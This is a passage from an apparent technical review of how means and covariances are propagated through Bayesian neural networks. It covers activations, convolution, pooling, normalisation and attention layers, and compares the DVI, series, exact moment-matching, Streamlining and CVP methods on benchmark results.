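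$$\Sigma_a\approx\begin{pmatrix}0.264&0.127\\0.127&0.264\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0.052&0\\0&0.052\end{pmatrix}.$$

The second matrix reduces the correlation, which would otherwise be 0.48. If the weights were correlated between units, this matrix would have off-diagonal entries too.

### How small correlations add up

*Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks* gives an extreme example of the error from dropping correlations. A standard Gaussian variable $X$ feeds $m$ hidden units that each copy it, and the output is the average of the copies, so it equals $X$ and has variance 1. Diagonal propagation keeps only the variances, so it treats the copies as independent and gives an output variance of $1/m$. With 100 copies, its standard deviation is ten times too small, and this factor grows without limit as $m$ grows.

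No real layer consists of copies, but much weaker correlations can do similar damage. If $m$ units each have variance 1 and every pair has correlation $\rho$, their average has variance

$$\frac{1+(m-1)\rho}{m}.$$

For 100 units with a correlation of only 0.1, this is 0.109, and diagonal propagation gives 0.01.

The argument for dropping correlations is that they shrink as layers get wider and vary in sign. Goulet, Nguyen and Amiri (2020), in *Tractable Approximate Gaussian Inference for Bayesian Neural Networks*, simulated a layer of independent Gaussian activations feeding two units in the next layer. They recorded the correlation between the two units for each of 1,000 sets of random weights. The correlations were centred on zero. They were often strong with fewer than ten activations in the first layer, and their spread narrowed steadily as that number rose. For random weights, the typical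 size of the correlation is about one over the square root of the number of activations, or roughly 0.3 with ten and 0.1 with 100.

Correlations of 0.1 are harmless if the positive and negative ones cancel in the next weighted sum, which happens when the weights are random. Training can prevent this cancellation by giving many units similar weights and then adding their outputs together. Goulet and colleagues acknowledge that their example is a simplification and point to empirical checks on trained networks for support.

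### An approximate covariance for the ReLU

A pass that keeps $\Sigma_a$ must also use it to compute the covariance of the activations after the non-linear function. The variances on the diagonal come from the one-dimensional formulas of the previous section. Each off-diagonal entry requires an average over two correlated Gaussian variables, which is a harder integral.

Deterministic variational inference (DVI), the method in the 2018 paper, approximates that integral from its behaviour at the extremes. If one of the two pre-activations is far above zero, its ReLU leaves it unchanged, and the integral has a simple closed form. DVI combines the closed forms for the two units into one symmetric expression, which is accurate whenever either mean is far from zero. The difference between the integral and this expression is a bump around the point where both means are zero. DVI approximates the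 bump with a Gaussian-shaped curve that has the same height and curvature at that point.

Let $\alpha_i=\mu_i/\sigma_i$ for each unit, let $\rho$ be the correlation of the pre-activations and let $\bar\rho=\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. The result is

$$\operatorname{Cov}(h_i,h_j)\approx\sigma_i\sigma_j\left[\rho\,\Phi(\alpha_i)\Phi(\alpha_j)+\frac{\rho g}{2\pi}\,e^{-q}\right],\qquad g=\arcsin\rho-\frac{\rho}{1+\bar\rho},$$

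$$q=\frac{\rho}{2g(1+\bar\rho)}\left(\alpha_i^2+\alpha_j^2\right)-\frac{\arcsin\rho-\rho}{g\rho}\,\alpha_i\alpha_j .$$

The formula in the paper's table is inconsistent with the paper's own construction, which requires the bump to be exact when both means are zero. The table gives $g$ with a plus sign and omits the $\rho$ in front of it. At zero means, with unit variances and $\rho=0.5$, the bump should be 0.020 high, but the printed formula gives 0.126.

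### A series in the correlation

Wright, Nakahira and Moura (2024), in *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks*, found a formula that works for any activation function whose mean under a Gaussian input is known. The function must act on each unit separately. Let $m_i$ be the mean of $h_i$ as a function of $\mu_i$, and let $m_i^{(k)}$ be its $k$-th derivative. Then

$$\operatorname{Cov}(h_i,h_j)=\sum_{k\ge 1}\frac{(\rho\,\sigma_i\sigma_j)^k}{k!}\;m_i^{(k)}\,m_j^{(k)}.$$

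The user differentiates the mean formula repeatedly and stops after as many terms as the accuracy requires. For the ReLU the first derivative of the mean is $\Phi(\alpha)$ and the second is $\phi(\alpha)/\sigma$, so the series begins

$$\operatorname{Cov}(h_i,h_j)=\sigma_i\sigma_j\left[\rho\,\Phi(\alpha_i)\Phi(\alpha_j)+\frac{\rho^2}{2}\phi(\alpha_i)\phi(\alpha_j)+\frac{\rho^3}{6}\alpha_i\alpha_j\,\phi(\alpha_i)\phi(\alpha_j)+\dots\right].$$

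The first term is the covariance of the pre-activations multiplied by each unit's probability of being on. Suppose the two outputs of the small network feed a second layer of ReLUs. The outputs have means 0.824 and 1.180, so both ReLUs are usually on, and the covariance falls only from 0.127 to 0.116. The first term accounts for all but about 0.0002 of the 0.116.

The later terms matter more when the means are near zero. With both means at zero, unit variances and $\rho=0.5$, the exact covariance is 0.1453. One term gives 0.1250, two give 0.1449 and four give 0.1453. At this correlation, with means from −5 to 5, Wright and colleagues measured a largest error of 0.020 for one term and 0.0004 for four.

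They measured an error of 0.116 for the DVI formula, which would make it much worse than a single term of the series. That is hard to believe, because the DVI formula is the first term plus a correction that is exact where the first term errs most. The misprinted version is off by 0.106 at that point, so the misprint probably accounts for most of the 0.116. With the signs given above, the formula's largest error over all means is about 0.0001. In *Exact Bayesian layers via characteristic functions*, Thompson, St-Onge and colleagues (2026) say that in practice the series needs at least four terms to outperform DVI, which fits the corrected formula much better.

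The series is inaccurate for variances. A variance is the covariance of a unit with itself, so $\rho=1$ and the powers of $\rho$ do not shrink. For a ReLU whose input has mean zero and unit variance, four terms give 0.336 when the exact variance is 0.341, and this shortfall recurs at every layer. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) gives the general argument for networks with fixed random weights and random inputs. In a layer of $n$ units, the off-diagonal covariances are typically of order $1/\sqrt n$, so the error from truncating the series falls quickly as the layer widens, but the error on the diagonal does not. The method therefore computes the variances exactly and uses the truncated series only for pairs of different units.

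### Exact formulas

*Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks* removes the truncation. Its formulas use $\Phi_2(h,k;\rho)$, the probability that two standard Gaussians with correlation $\rho$ fall below $h$ and $k$ respectively, and the corresponding density $\phi_2$. They also use the derivative of $\Phi_2$ in its first argument. With $\bar\rho=\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ as before, this is

$$\Psi(h,k;\rho)=\phi(h)\,\Phi\big((k-\rho h)/\bar\rho\big).$$

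For the ReLU, with $c=\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2$ the covariance of the pre-activations,

$$\begin{aligned}\mathbb{E}[h_1h_2]={}&(\mu_1\mu_2+c)\,\Phi_2(\alpha_1,\alpha_2;\rho)+\mu_2\sigma_1\Psi(\alpha_1,\alpha_2;\rho)\\&+\mu_1\sigma_2\Psi(\alpha_2,\alpha_1;\rho)+\sigma_1\sigma_2(1-\rho^2)\,\phi_2(\alpha_1,\alpha_2;\rho),\end{aligned}$$

and subtracting the product of the two means gives the covariance.

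The GELU has the same structure. Write $s_i=\sqrt{1+\sigma_i^2}$, $\eta_i=\mu_i/s_i$ and $r=c/(s_1s_2)$. Then

$$\begin{aligned}\mathbb{E}[h_1h_2]={}&(\mu_1\mu_2+c)\,\Phi_2(\eta_1,\eta_2;r)+\frac{\mu_2\sigma_1^2+\mu_1c/s_1^2}{s_1}\,\Psi(\eta_1,\eta_2;r)\\&+\frac{\mu_1\sigma_2^2+\mu_2c/s_2^2}{s_2}\,\Psi(\eta_2,\eta_1;r)\\&+\frac{\sigma_1^2\sigma_2^2+c^2\left(1/s_1^2+1/s_2^2-1\right)}{s_1s_2}\,\phi_2(\eta_1,\eta_2;r).\end{aligned}$$

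For a step function the covariance is $\Phi_2(\alpha_1,\alpha_2;\rho)-\Phi(\alpha_1)\Phi(\alpha_2)$. The sine needs no special functions at all:

$$\operatorname{Cov}(h_1,h_2)=\tfrac12e^{-(\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2)/2}\left[(e^{c}-1)\cos(\mu_1-\mu_2)-(e^{-c}-1)\cos(\mu_1+\mu_2)\right].$$

"Exact" here means exact for Gaussian pre-activations, given a way to evaluate $\Phi_2$. Many software packages evaluate it by random or quasi-random sampling, which is too slow to repeat for every pair of units in a layer. Subtracting $\Phi(h)\Phi(k)$ from $\Phi_2(h,k;\rho)$ also loses precision when the two are nearly equal. The paper avoids both problems by writing the difference as an integral over the correlation from zero to $\rho$ and approximating the integral using ten fixed points.

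### What full covariance costs

In a layer with $d$ inputs and $d$ outputs, the slowest step is computing $M\Sigma_hM^{\top}$, the product of three $d\times d$ matrices. This takes time proportional to $d^3$, compared with $d^2$ for an ordinary pass through the layer. All three full-covariance methods need this step, so a better formula for the non-linear function would still leave the running time cubic in $d$.

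| Method | Time per layer | Memory per layer | Covariance of two activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal propagation | $d^2$ | $d$ | set to zero |
| DVI | $d^3$ | $d^2$ | approximate formula |
| Series with $k$ terms | $d^3+kd^2$ | $d^2$ | truncated |
| Exact formulas | $d^3$, plus $d^2$ evaluations of $\Phi_2$ | $d^2$ | exact for Gaussian inputs |
| Monte Carlo, $S$ weight draws | $Sd^2$ | $Sd$ | implicit in the samples |

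In the DVI paper's timings on a Tesla V100 GPU, propagating a full covariance through one layer of practical size took about as long as drawing 300 weight samples. The diagonal version took about as long as one sample, even though it needs three matrix products, because sampling must also generate a random number for every weight.

The exact formulas take more computation. The 2026 paper reports times for its GELU version and for $2^{16}$ (65,536) quasi-random samples, which are evenly spread points that give faster convergence than ordinary random ones. On a residual network with five hidden layers of 400 units, the analytic pass took 88 milliseconds and the sampling took 1.79 seconds. With 20 hidden layers of 100 units, they took 24 and 878 milliseconds. If sampling time is proportional to the number of samples, the analytic pass takes as long as about 3,200 samples on the first network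 and 1,800 on the second. These networks had fixed weights and random inputs, so each sample took less computation than in a Bayesian network, where every sample needs a new set of weights.

In a transformer, memory limits full covariance propagation before computing time does. A transformer splits its input into tokens, such as word fragments or image patches, and holds a list of activations for each. A modest transformer with 200 tokens and 768 activations per token has 153,600 activations in a layer. Their variances take up 0.6 megabytes in 32-bit numbers, but their covariance matrix has 23.6 billion entries and takes up 94 gigabytes, for one layer and one input. Storing only half of the matrix, which is symmetric, still takes too much memory. Applying one weight matrix to the full covariance also takes about 300,000 times as many operations as applying it to the activations. The exact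 formulas do not cover the softmax function inside attention, the operation that lets tokens exchange information. Diagonal propagation is therefore the practical choice for transformers, and Wieczorek and colleagues use it.

### How accurate the full-covariance pass is

Wright and colleagues tested their series on ReLU networks with fixed random weights and Gaussian inputs, using 75,000 samples as the reference. For fully connected networks with eight layers, the ratio of sampled to computed output variance averaged 1.016 over 200 trials, with a standard deviation of 0.017. An earlier method, which approximates the network by linear pieces, averaged 1.067 with a standard deviation of 0.419. On a convolutional network trained on handwritten digits, the ratios for the ten outputs ran from 1.001 to 1.009, while the earlier method's ran from 1.38 to 1.73. So in these networks, the variance computed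 with the Gaussian approximation and correlations kept differed from the sampled variance by only a percent or two.

The tests in *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks* are broader and harsher. They use one network of each of 36 kinds, all with three inputs and one output. The networks are either wide (five hidden layers of 400 units) or deep (20 hidden layers of 100), with random or trained weights, and with or without residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. The activation functions are the GELU, the ReLU, the sine, the step and the probit, a smooth S-shaped curve. Trained step networks are left out because a step has no useful gradient. Each network receives Gaussian inputs with variances of 0.01, 1 and 100, which makes 108 cases.

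The score is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the computed Gaussian and the Gaussian with the true mean and variance, estimated from twenty runs of 65,536 quasi-random samples. At the largest input variance, linearisation's divergence was a median of 340 times that of exact moment matching. The median ratios were 33 and 2,000 for two versions of the unscented transform, which passes a few chosen input points through the network and fits a Gaussian to the results. At the smallest variance, moment matching still had a lower divergence than linearisation in all 32 cases where linearisation gave a finite score. The other four cases are presumably the step networks, whose zero slope makes the linearised variance zero.

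We can learn little from these ratios about how much error dropping correlations adds, because the linearised baseline also keeps the full covariance. The ratio of 340 measures the difference between using a tangent and using a true average. The main text gives no median for diagonal propagation, but reports that it often made the output distribution too narrow, as in the averaging example. This happened, for instance, in the wide, trained sine networks at the smallest input variance. The trained networks were fitted to only ten random data points, so they may not have the correlations that training on real data produces.

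The same paper's comparison on Bayesian networks used one hidden layer of GELUs and eleven regression datasets from the UCI repository, a standard public collection. It compared the exact formulas with the series cut off after one to five terms, using a million draws from each trained posterior as the reference. On the two datasets the paper highlights, concrete strength and Parkinson's symptoms, the series improved with each added term but remained less accurate than the exact formulas. The paper reports an overall improvement of an order of magnitude in KL divergence.

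However, this experiment cannot test correlations, because the units of a first hidden layer are independent and every covariance between two of them is zero. The series can introduce error only in the variances, where $\rho=1$ and it converges slowly. Diagonal propagation with the exact GELU variance would have matched the exact method here with a fraction of the computation.

### Why the diagonal version scores so well

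Keeping only the variances reduced accuracy little, if at all, which the DVI paper describes as surprising. The paper compares this version with the full one, which keeps the correlations, by training both on nine UCI regression datasets and measuring average log-likelihood on held-out data, where higher is better. On seven datasets the two versions were within 0.01 of each other. The full version led by 0.05 on a building energy dataset (−1.01 against −1.06) and by 0.07 on a naval propulsion dataset (6.29 against 6.22). The standard errors on those two were 0.04 to 0.06, so neither gap is clear. Both versions beat training with ten weight samples by a wide margin on some datasets, such as the yacht data, where they scored −0.47 and sampling scored −0.68.

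The networks in this comparison had a single hidden layer of 50 units, or 100 for the largest dataset. Thompson and colleagues show that the units in such a layer are independent once the input is fixed, so the hidden covariances that the diagonal version drops were already zero. The only correlation that could matter is between the network's two outputs, the predicted value and the logarithm of the noise variance. The benchmark therefore gives no evidence that correlations are unimportant in deeper networks.

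It also explains the mixed results of Wright and colleagues, who trained networks of the same size on the same nine datasets with their more accurate covariances. They found modest gains on some datasets and no gain or a small loss on others. They suggested that the DVI formula may already be accurate enough, or that independent weights limit the value of a better covariance. With one hidden layer, independent weights remove almost all of that value.

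Training can also hide errors, at any depth. *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks* illustrates this with a deliberately wrong rule. Let $Z$ be a standard Gaussian, and suppose a program computes the variance of $aZ$ as $2a$, when the true variance is $a^2$. If fitting the data requires a variance of 1, training with the wrong rule settles on $a=0.5$, and the program's predictions fit the data perfectly, but samples from the trained model would have a variance of 0.25. A network trained with diagonal propagation can adjust its weight variances in the same way, so that the diagonal pass predicts well even though its variances are wrong for those weights.

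This compensation is lost when the weight distribution comes from elsewhere, for example from sampled training, and the diagonal pass is used only for prediction. Wieczorek and colleagues work in that setting, and they rescale the variances using held-out data, which partly replaces the compensation. A single scale factor can correct a layer whose variances are all too small by a similar proportion, but not the small network's two outputs, where the variance of the average is 29% too low and the variance of the difference is 68% too high.

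## Convolution, pooling, residual, normalisation and attention layers

The rules so far cover dense layers and activation functions that act on each unit separately. Image classifiers and transformers also contain convolutions, pooling, residual connections, normalisation and attention, and a single pass needs a rule for each. Most of these rules ignore a correlation. Convolutions and attention use the same weights in many places, so the ignored correlations are larger than in a dense network.

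### Convolution and average pooling

A convolution slides a small grid of weights, called a kernel, over an image and computes a weighted sum at each position. Each sum follows the dense rule. Let $M$ and $V$ hold the kernel's weight means and variances, and let $*$ stand for convolution. Then

$$\mu_a=M*\mu_x+\mu_b,\qquad \sigma_a^2=(V+M\odot M)*\sigma_x^2+V*\mu_x^2+\sigma_b^2 .$$

Carrying means and variances through a convolutional layer takes three convolutions instead of one. The mean and variance of each output are exact if the inputs under the kernel are independent of one another.

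The outputs at different positions are correlated, even in the first layer. The pre-activations of a dense first layer are independent, but all positions of a convolution share one kernel. Li, Klasson and colleagues (2025), in *Streamlining Prediction in Bayesian Deep Learning*, derive the covariance between two positions in the general case. For known pixel values $x$ and independent kernel weights it reduces to

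$$\operatorname{Cov}(a_p,a_q)=\sum_i\sigma_{w_i}^2\,x_{p+i}\,x_{q+i}.$$

Suppose a kernel of two weights, each with variance 0.04, slides along the input (1, 2, 2). Its two outputs have variances 0.20 and 0.32 and a covariance of 0.24, so their correlation is 0.95. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar, so correlations this high are common. In later layers the inputs are also uncertain, and neighbouring windows share some of them, which adds more correlation.

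Average pooling replaces a block of $m$ activations with their average. The output mean is the average of the input means, and diagonal propagation computes the output variance as the sum of the input variances divided by $m^2$. For the two outputs above, this gives 0.13, while the true variance is 0.25. The error can be much larger at the end of an image classifier, where many networks average each channel over the whole image. ResNet-50 averages 49 positions there for a standard ImageNet photograph. If the activations at those positions were perfectly correlated and had equal variances, the diagonal rule would give a standard deviation seven times too small.

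### Max pooling

Max pooling keeps only the largest activation in each block. The maximum of two Gaussians is not Gaussian, but its mean follows from the ReLU formula, because $\max(a_1,a_2)=a_2+\max(0,a_1-a_2)$ and the difference $a_1-a_2$ is Gaussian. Write $\theta^2=\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2-2\operatorname{Cov}(a_1,a_2)$ for the variance of that difference, and let $\delta=(\mu_1-\mu_2)/\theta$. The first two moments of the maximum are

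$$\mathbb{E}[h]=\mu_1\Phi(\delta)+\mu_2\Phi(-\delta)+\theta\,\phi(\delta),$$

$$\mathbb{E}[h^2]=(\mu_1^2+\sigma_1^2)\,\Phi(\delta)+(\mu_2^2+\sigma_2^2)\,\Phi(-\delta)+(\mu_1+\mu_2)\,\theta\,\phi(\delta).$$

These are exact for two jointly Gaussian inputs. The usual pooling block has four inputs, so a program can take the maximum of each pair, approximate each result as a Gaussian, and take the maximum of those. For four independent standard Gaussians, this gives a mean of 1.030 and a variance of 0.465, close to the exact values of 1.029 and 0.492.

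Assuming independence does more harm, because a diagonal pass has to set the covariance in $\theta^2$ to zero. If the four activations are copies of one standard Gaussian, their maximum has mean 0 and variance 1, but the pass computes a mean of 1.030 and a variance of 0.465. The neglected correlation shifts the mean by about one standard deviation here, whereas in average pooling it would affect only the variance. The linearised alternative passes on the mean and variance of whichever input has the largest mean. This gives the correct result for the four copies, but for four independent standard Gaussians its mean is too low by 1.03.

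Max pooling is also surprisingly slow. Klein and colleagues found that a general-purpose operator from Roth's work took 12.1 milliseconds in LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, on a batch of ten images. A version written for blocks of fixed size took 3.5 milliseconds. Even so, the two pooling layers used about 30% of the running time in their profile of the tuned network, compared with about 17% for the two convolutions.

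### Batch normalisation and residual connections

Batch normalisation rescales each channel using a mean $m$ and a variance $v$ collected during training, then applies a learned scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$. At prediction time $m$ and $v$ are constants, so the layer is a linear function of its input. If $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are also fixed,

$$\mu_y=\gamma\,\frac{\mu_x-m}{\sqrt{v+\epsilon}}+\beta,\qquad \sigma_y^2=\frac{\gamma^2\sigma_x^2}{v+\epsilon},$$

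where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The rule itself adds no error, but $m$ and $v$ must suit the activations that the pass produces. Statistics collected from the mean network leave out the spread due to the weights, and they also miss the upward shift that uncertainty causes at every ReLU. Statistics collected under sampled weights include both.

A residual connection adds a block's input to its output, so that $y=x+h(x)$. The usual rule adds the means and adds the variances:

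$$\mu_y=\mu_x+\mu_h,\qquad \sigma_y^2=\sigma_x^2+\sigma_h^2 .$$

The variance rule treats the branch $h(x)$ as independent of the skip path $x$, although the branch is computed from $x$, so it omits the term $2\operatorname{Cov}(x,h(x))$. If $x$ is a standard Gaussian and the branch is a ReLU, the sum has variance 2.341, but the rule gives 1.341. If the branch subtracts the ReLU instead, the true variance is 0.341, and the rule still gives 1.341. Under the rule, the variance on the skip path can only grow from block to block, whereas a real branch can reduce the variance by cancelling part of its input. Li and colleagues use the rule and call its independence assumption potentially harmful.

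The missing covariance has a simple form when the activation function acts on a pre-activation $a$ that is jointly Gaussian with $x$:

$$\operatorname{Cov}(x,g(a))=\operatorname{Cov}(x,a)\;\mathbb{E}[g'(a)].$$

For a ReLU, the average slope $\mathbb{E}[g'(a)]$ is $\Phi(\alpha)$, the probability that the unit is on. *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks* uses such identities to derive exact means and covariances for layers of the form $g(Ax+b)+Cx+d$, where the skip path may have its own weights $C$. The method keeps the full covariance matrix. In a diagonal pass, the missing term for each activation is twice its variance times the average slope of the branch's matching output with respect to that activation. Neither of the two systems for large networks described below includes this term.

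Klein and colleagues ran the PFP on ResNet-18, which has convolutions, batch normalisation and eight residual blocks, using weights fitted by sampling. After they rescaled the weight variances, accuracy on CIFAR-10 photos was 91.5%, the same as with sampled weights. On the harder CINIC-10, accuracy fell from 81.5% with sampled weights to 62.7% with the PFP. They suggest that the Gaussian approximation becomes inaccurate on harder tasks. But the PFP also treats neighbouring pixels as independent and adds variances across every skip connection, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of these three approximations.

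### Layer normalisation

Transformers mostly use layer normalisation, which computes its statistics from the activations of the current token. For a token with $D$ activations,

$$y=\gamma\odot\frac{x-m(x)}{\sqrt{s^2(x)+\epsilon}}+\beta,$$

where $m(x)$ and $s^2(x)$ are the mean and variance across those $D$ activations. Since $s^2(x)$ depends on the uncertain input, the layer is not linear.

Li and colleagues treat the layer as linear. Wieczorek and colleagues describe the resulting rule as replacing $s^2(x)$ with $s^2(\mu_x)$, the variance across the mean activations. The output mean is then just the layer applied to the input means, as in the mean network. Their own rule replaces $s^2(x)$ with its expected value. Averaging the square of each centred activation over its distribution gives

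$$\mathbb{E}[s^2(x)]=s^2(\mu_x)+\left(1-\frac1D\right)\bar\sigma^2,$$

where $\bar\sigma^2$ is the average of the $D$ input variances. With this constant in the denominator the layer is linear again, and for fixed $\gamma$ and $\beta$ its output moments are

$$\mu_{y,d}=\gamma_d\,\frac{\mu_{x,d}-m(\mu_x)}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[s^2(x)]+\epsilon}}+\beta_d,\qquad \sigma_{y,d}^2=\gamma_d^2\,\frac{(1-\tfrac2D)\,\sigma_{x,d}^2+\tfrac1D\bar\sigma^2}{\mathbb{E}[s^2(x)]+\epsilon}.$$

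For four activations with means 1, −1, 1 and −1, each with variance 1, and with $\gamma=1$, $\beta=0$ and $\epsilon=0$, linearisation gives output means of ±1 and variances of 0.75. The expectation rule uses a denominator of $\sqrt{1.75}$, which gives means of ±0.756 and variances of 0.429. With these settings, layer normalisation always produces outputs whose average square is 1. The expectation rule preserves this property, since 0.756² + 0.429 = 1, but linearisation gives an average square of 1.75.

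Wieczorek and colleagues checked both rules against sampling. On synthetic inputs with variances between 0 and 5, their expectation rule closely matched the averages of 4,000 draws, while the error of linearisation grew with the input variance. The paper's main text states that linearisation underestimates the variance, but an appendix caption states that it overestimates both the variance and the size of the mean. The formula supports the caption, because linearisation divides by too small a number. The expectation rule also had the smaller error on activations from trained transformers.

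The expectation rule still requires independent activations. Suppose the four activations in the example all shift by the same random amount, with variance 1. Layer normalisation subtracts this shift, so the true outputs are ±1 with zero variance. With a diagonal covariance, the rule omits the correlation between activations, so it still gives ±0.756 with variance 0.429.

### Attention

An attention layer multiplies the token activations $H$ by three weight matrices to get queries $Q=HW_Q$, keys $K=HW_K$ and values $V=HW_V$. It then compares each query with every key and averages the values according to the results:

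$$A=\operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right),\qquad y=AV .$$

Here $d_k$ is the dimension of a key vector. The softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and these weights form the matrix $A$, called the attention map.

The moments of this softmax's output cannot be computed exactly. The scores are products of two quantities that both depend on $H$, so the weighted-sum rule does not apply to them, and the mean of a softmax with Gaussian inputs has no closed form. Sampling only the softmax is practical at the network's output, which has a single vector of scores. But a ViT-Base image transformer with 196 patches has 12 attention heads in each of 12 layers, so each draw would need about 5.5 million attention weights.

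Li and colleagues avoid the problem by computing $A$ from the means alone and treating it as fixed. Variance comes back in through the values, whose moments follow from the weighted-sum rule:

$$\mu_y=A\,\mu_V,\qquad \sigma_y^2=(A\odot A)\,\sigma_V^2 .$$

Wieczorek and colleagues use the same rule. The rule ignores the variances of $W_Q$ and $W_K$, so it carries no uncertainty about which tokens matter. For example, a token may attend to two others, whose values are 1 and −1. If their scores are equal on average, the fixed attention map gives each an attention weight of one half, and the output is 0 with no variance. If the difference between the scores also has a standard deviation of 2 over draws of $W_Q$ and $W_K$, the true output has a standard deviation of 0.63.

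The rule also treats the values of different tokens as independent, although they all depend on the same $W_V$. Shared kernels cause the same problem. If 196 identical tokens receive equal weight, the rule gives a variance 196 times too small.

Li and colleagues tested the correlation between the coordinates of a single token's value, not the correlation between tokens. Keeping the correlation between coordinates barely changed accuracy or NLL on five image datasets, but raised the time for one image from 4.4 to 14.7 milliseconds.

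### Two systems for large networks

Li and colleagues' system, Streamlining, combines linearised activation functions and layer normalisation with the fixed attention map and the additive residual rule. It then multiplies the output variance by a single scale factor, chosen to minimise NLL on validation data.

Streamlining was tested on ViT-Base with weight distributions only in the attention layers of the last two blocks. Compared with 50 draws from the same IVON posterior, it had lower NLL and ECE on all five image datasets, with accuracy within 0.3 points. On CIFAR-100, its NLL was 0.47 against 0.64 and its ECE 2.4% against 7.0%. But only Streamlining had a fitted scale, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the propagated variances.

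Calibrated Variance Propagation (CVP), from Wieczorek and colleagues, keeps Streamlining's rules for attention and residual connections but uses exact moments for the activation functions and the expectation rule for layer normalisation. It also multiplies the variance by a separate fitted scale before each activation function and normalisation layer, where the variance affects the output mean. CVP fits these scales by minimising NLL on held-out data for ten epochs, with all the weights frozen.

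With linearisation, a pass has the same mean logits as the mean network, so only the variances can change how it ranks its answers by confidence. Multiplying all the output variances by one factor can correct a model that is overconfident on average, because a larger variance moves every probability towards a less certain value. But it doesn't change which inputs have the larger variances. Two inputs can swap places in the confidence ranking only if their mean logits are close and their variances are not.

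Temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one fitted number, has the same limitation. On NLVR2, where the model judges whether a sentence about two photographs is true, temperature scaling cut the mean network's ECE from 5.9% to 1.2%. But with only two possible answers, dividing the logits cannot change how the inputs rank by confidence, so every measure of that ranking stayed the same.

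CVP's scales act inside the network, so they change how much each layer contributes to the final variance. These contributions differ between inputs. The scales also change the means, because the later activation and normalisation rules depend on the variance.

### CVP's results

Wieczorek and colleagues tested CVP on six benchmarks, all with IVON posteriors. Three are image classification tasks: ImageNet with ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 with ViT-Base, and CIFAR-10 with a small transformer of 1.8 million parameters. The other three use both images and text. They tested BEiT-3 on NLVR2 and on VQAv2, a collection of questions about photographs, and ViLT on VQAv2.

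They measured how well confidence ranks the answers by letting the model skip the inputs where its confidence is lowest. Coverage at 1% risk is the largest share of inputs the model can answer with an error rate below 1%. The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) summarises the error rate over all levels of coverage, and lower is better. This table gives averages over the six benchmarks, with time relative to one sampled pass.

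| Method | Time | Accuracy (%) | AURC | Coverage at 1% risk (%) | NLL | ECE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean network | 0.9 | 78.4 | 6.39 | 25.9 | 1.37 | 5.42 |
| Mean network, temperature scaled | 0.9 | 78.4 | 6.39 | 25.9 | 1.35 | 2.98 |
| 2 samples | 2.0 | 77.6 | 6.84 | 25.7 | 1.38 | 2.76 |
| 4 samples | 4.0 | 78.1 | 6.52 | 27.4 | 1.36 | 2.16 |
| Streamlining | 2.2 | 78.4 | 6.39 | 25.5 | 1.35 | 3.06 |
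| CVP | 2.3 | 78.8 | 6.16 | 29.2 | 1.32 | 2.06 |

Streamlining performs almost the same as the temperature-scaled mean network, which takes less than half the time. CVP is best in every column except time, though its gains are mostly modest. The largest gains that Wieczorek and colleagues highlight are over Streamlining at the strictest risk level, 0.5%. On NLVR2, coverage rose from 8.2% to 14.6%, but using four samples reached 14.0%, and the standard errors were above two points.

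The results for individual benchmarks show where sampling is better calibrated.

| Benchmark | AURC, mean network | AURC, 4 samples | AURC, CVP | ECE, 2 samples (%) | ECE, 4 samples (%) | ECE, CVP (%) | CVP time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 6.26 | 6.49 | 6.18 | 1.18 | 1.60 | 1.40 | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-100, ViT-Base | 2.42 | 2.32 | 2.16 | 2.69 | 1.99 | 1.91 | 2.6 |
| CIFAR-10, small ViT | 5.84 | 6.14 | 5.52 | 2.79 | 1.21 | 0.91 | 2.2 |
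| VQAv2, BEiT-3 | 7.67 | 7.76 | 7.57 | 2.53 | 2.15 | 3.17 | 2.3 |
| NLVR2, BEiT-3 | 5.61 | 5.55 | 5.24 | 4.48 | 3.93 | 1.27 | 2.5 |
| VQAv2, ViLT | 10.53 | 10.87 | 10.30 | 2.90 | 2.06 | 3.69 | 2.2 |

On both VQAv2 benchmarks, two samples give a lower ECE than CVP, and four give a much lower one. On ImageNet, two samples beat CVP but four do not. CVP's weaker calibration on VQAv2 may be because the fitted scales minimise the loss over thousands of separately scored answers, while ECE depends only on the confidence in the chosen answer. Temperature scaling, which has the same training objective, also barely helped on VQAv2, reducing ECE only from 3.83% to 3.74% with BEiT-3.

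Wieczorek and colleagues' tables, including those in the appendices, use at most four samples. This is a fair comparison at similar running time, but it cannot show whether CVP matches predictions made with many samples. Li and colleagues varied the number of samples from 10 to 100 for ViT-Base on CIFAR-10 and found that performance levelled off at about 50.

If the shortfall from sampling shrinks in proportion to $1/S$, a rough extrapolation from the averages at two and four samples gives a limiting AURC of about 6.20 and a limiting coverage of about 29.1%. CVP's figures are 6.16 and 29.2%, so it would rank answers about as well as unlimited sampling. Two points are too few to test the $1/S$ assumption, though.

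Wieczorek and colleagues tuned the training settings for the AURC of predictions averaged over eight samples, so the choice of posterior probably did not favour CVP. However, the calibration comparison favoured CVP, because CVP's scales were fitted to held-out data and the sampled predictions had no such adjustment.

After compilation, on an Nvidia A100 graphics processor, CVP took 2.2 to 2.9 times as long as one sampled pass, and Streamlining took 2.0 to 2.6 times as long. Li and colleagues measured a smaller overhead for Streamlining, at 4.4 milliseconds per image compared with 3.7 for an ordinary pass, probably because they had weight distributions in only two of the twelve blocks. CVP roughly doubles the memory needed for weights and activations.

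### Which parts of CVP matter

Wieczorek and colleagues removed CVP's components one at a time, again averaging the results over the six benchmarks. The full method's figures differ slightly from those above, presumably because they come from separate runs.

| Version | AURC | Coverage at 1% risk (%) | NLL | ECE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full CVP | 6.20 | 28.7 | 1.33 | 2.19 |
| Linearised normalisation | 6.34 | 26.0 | 1.35 | 2.06 |
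| Linearised activation functions | 6.29 | 28.2 | 1.37 | 3.52 |
| One scale at the output | 6.48 | 26.4 | 1.35 | 2.24 |
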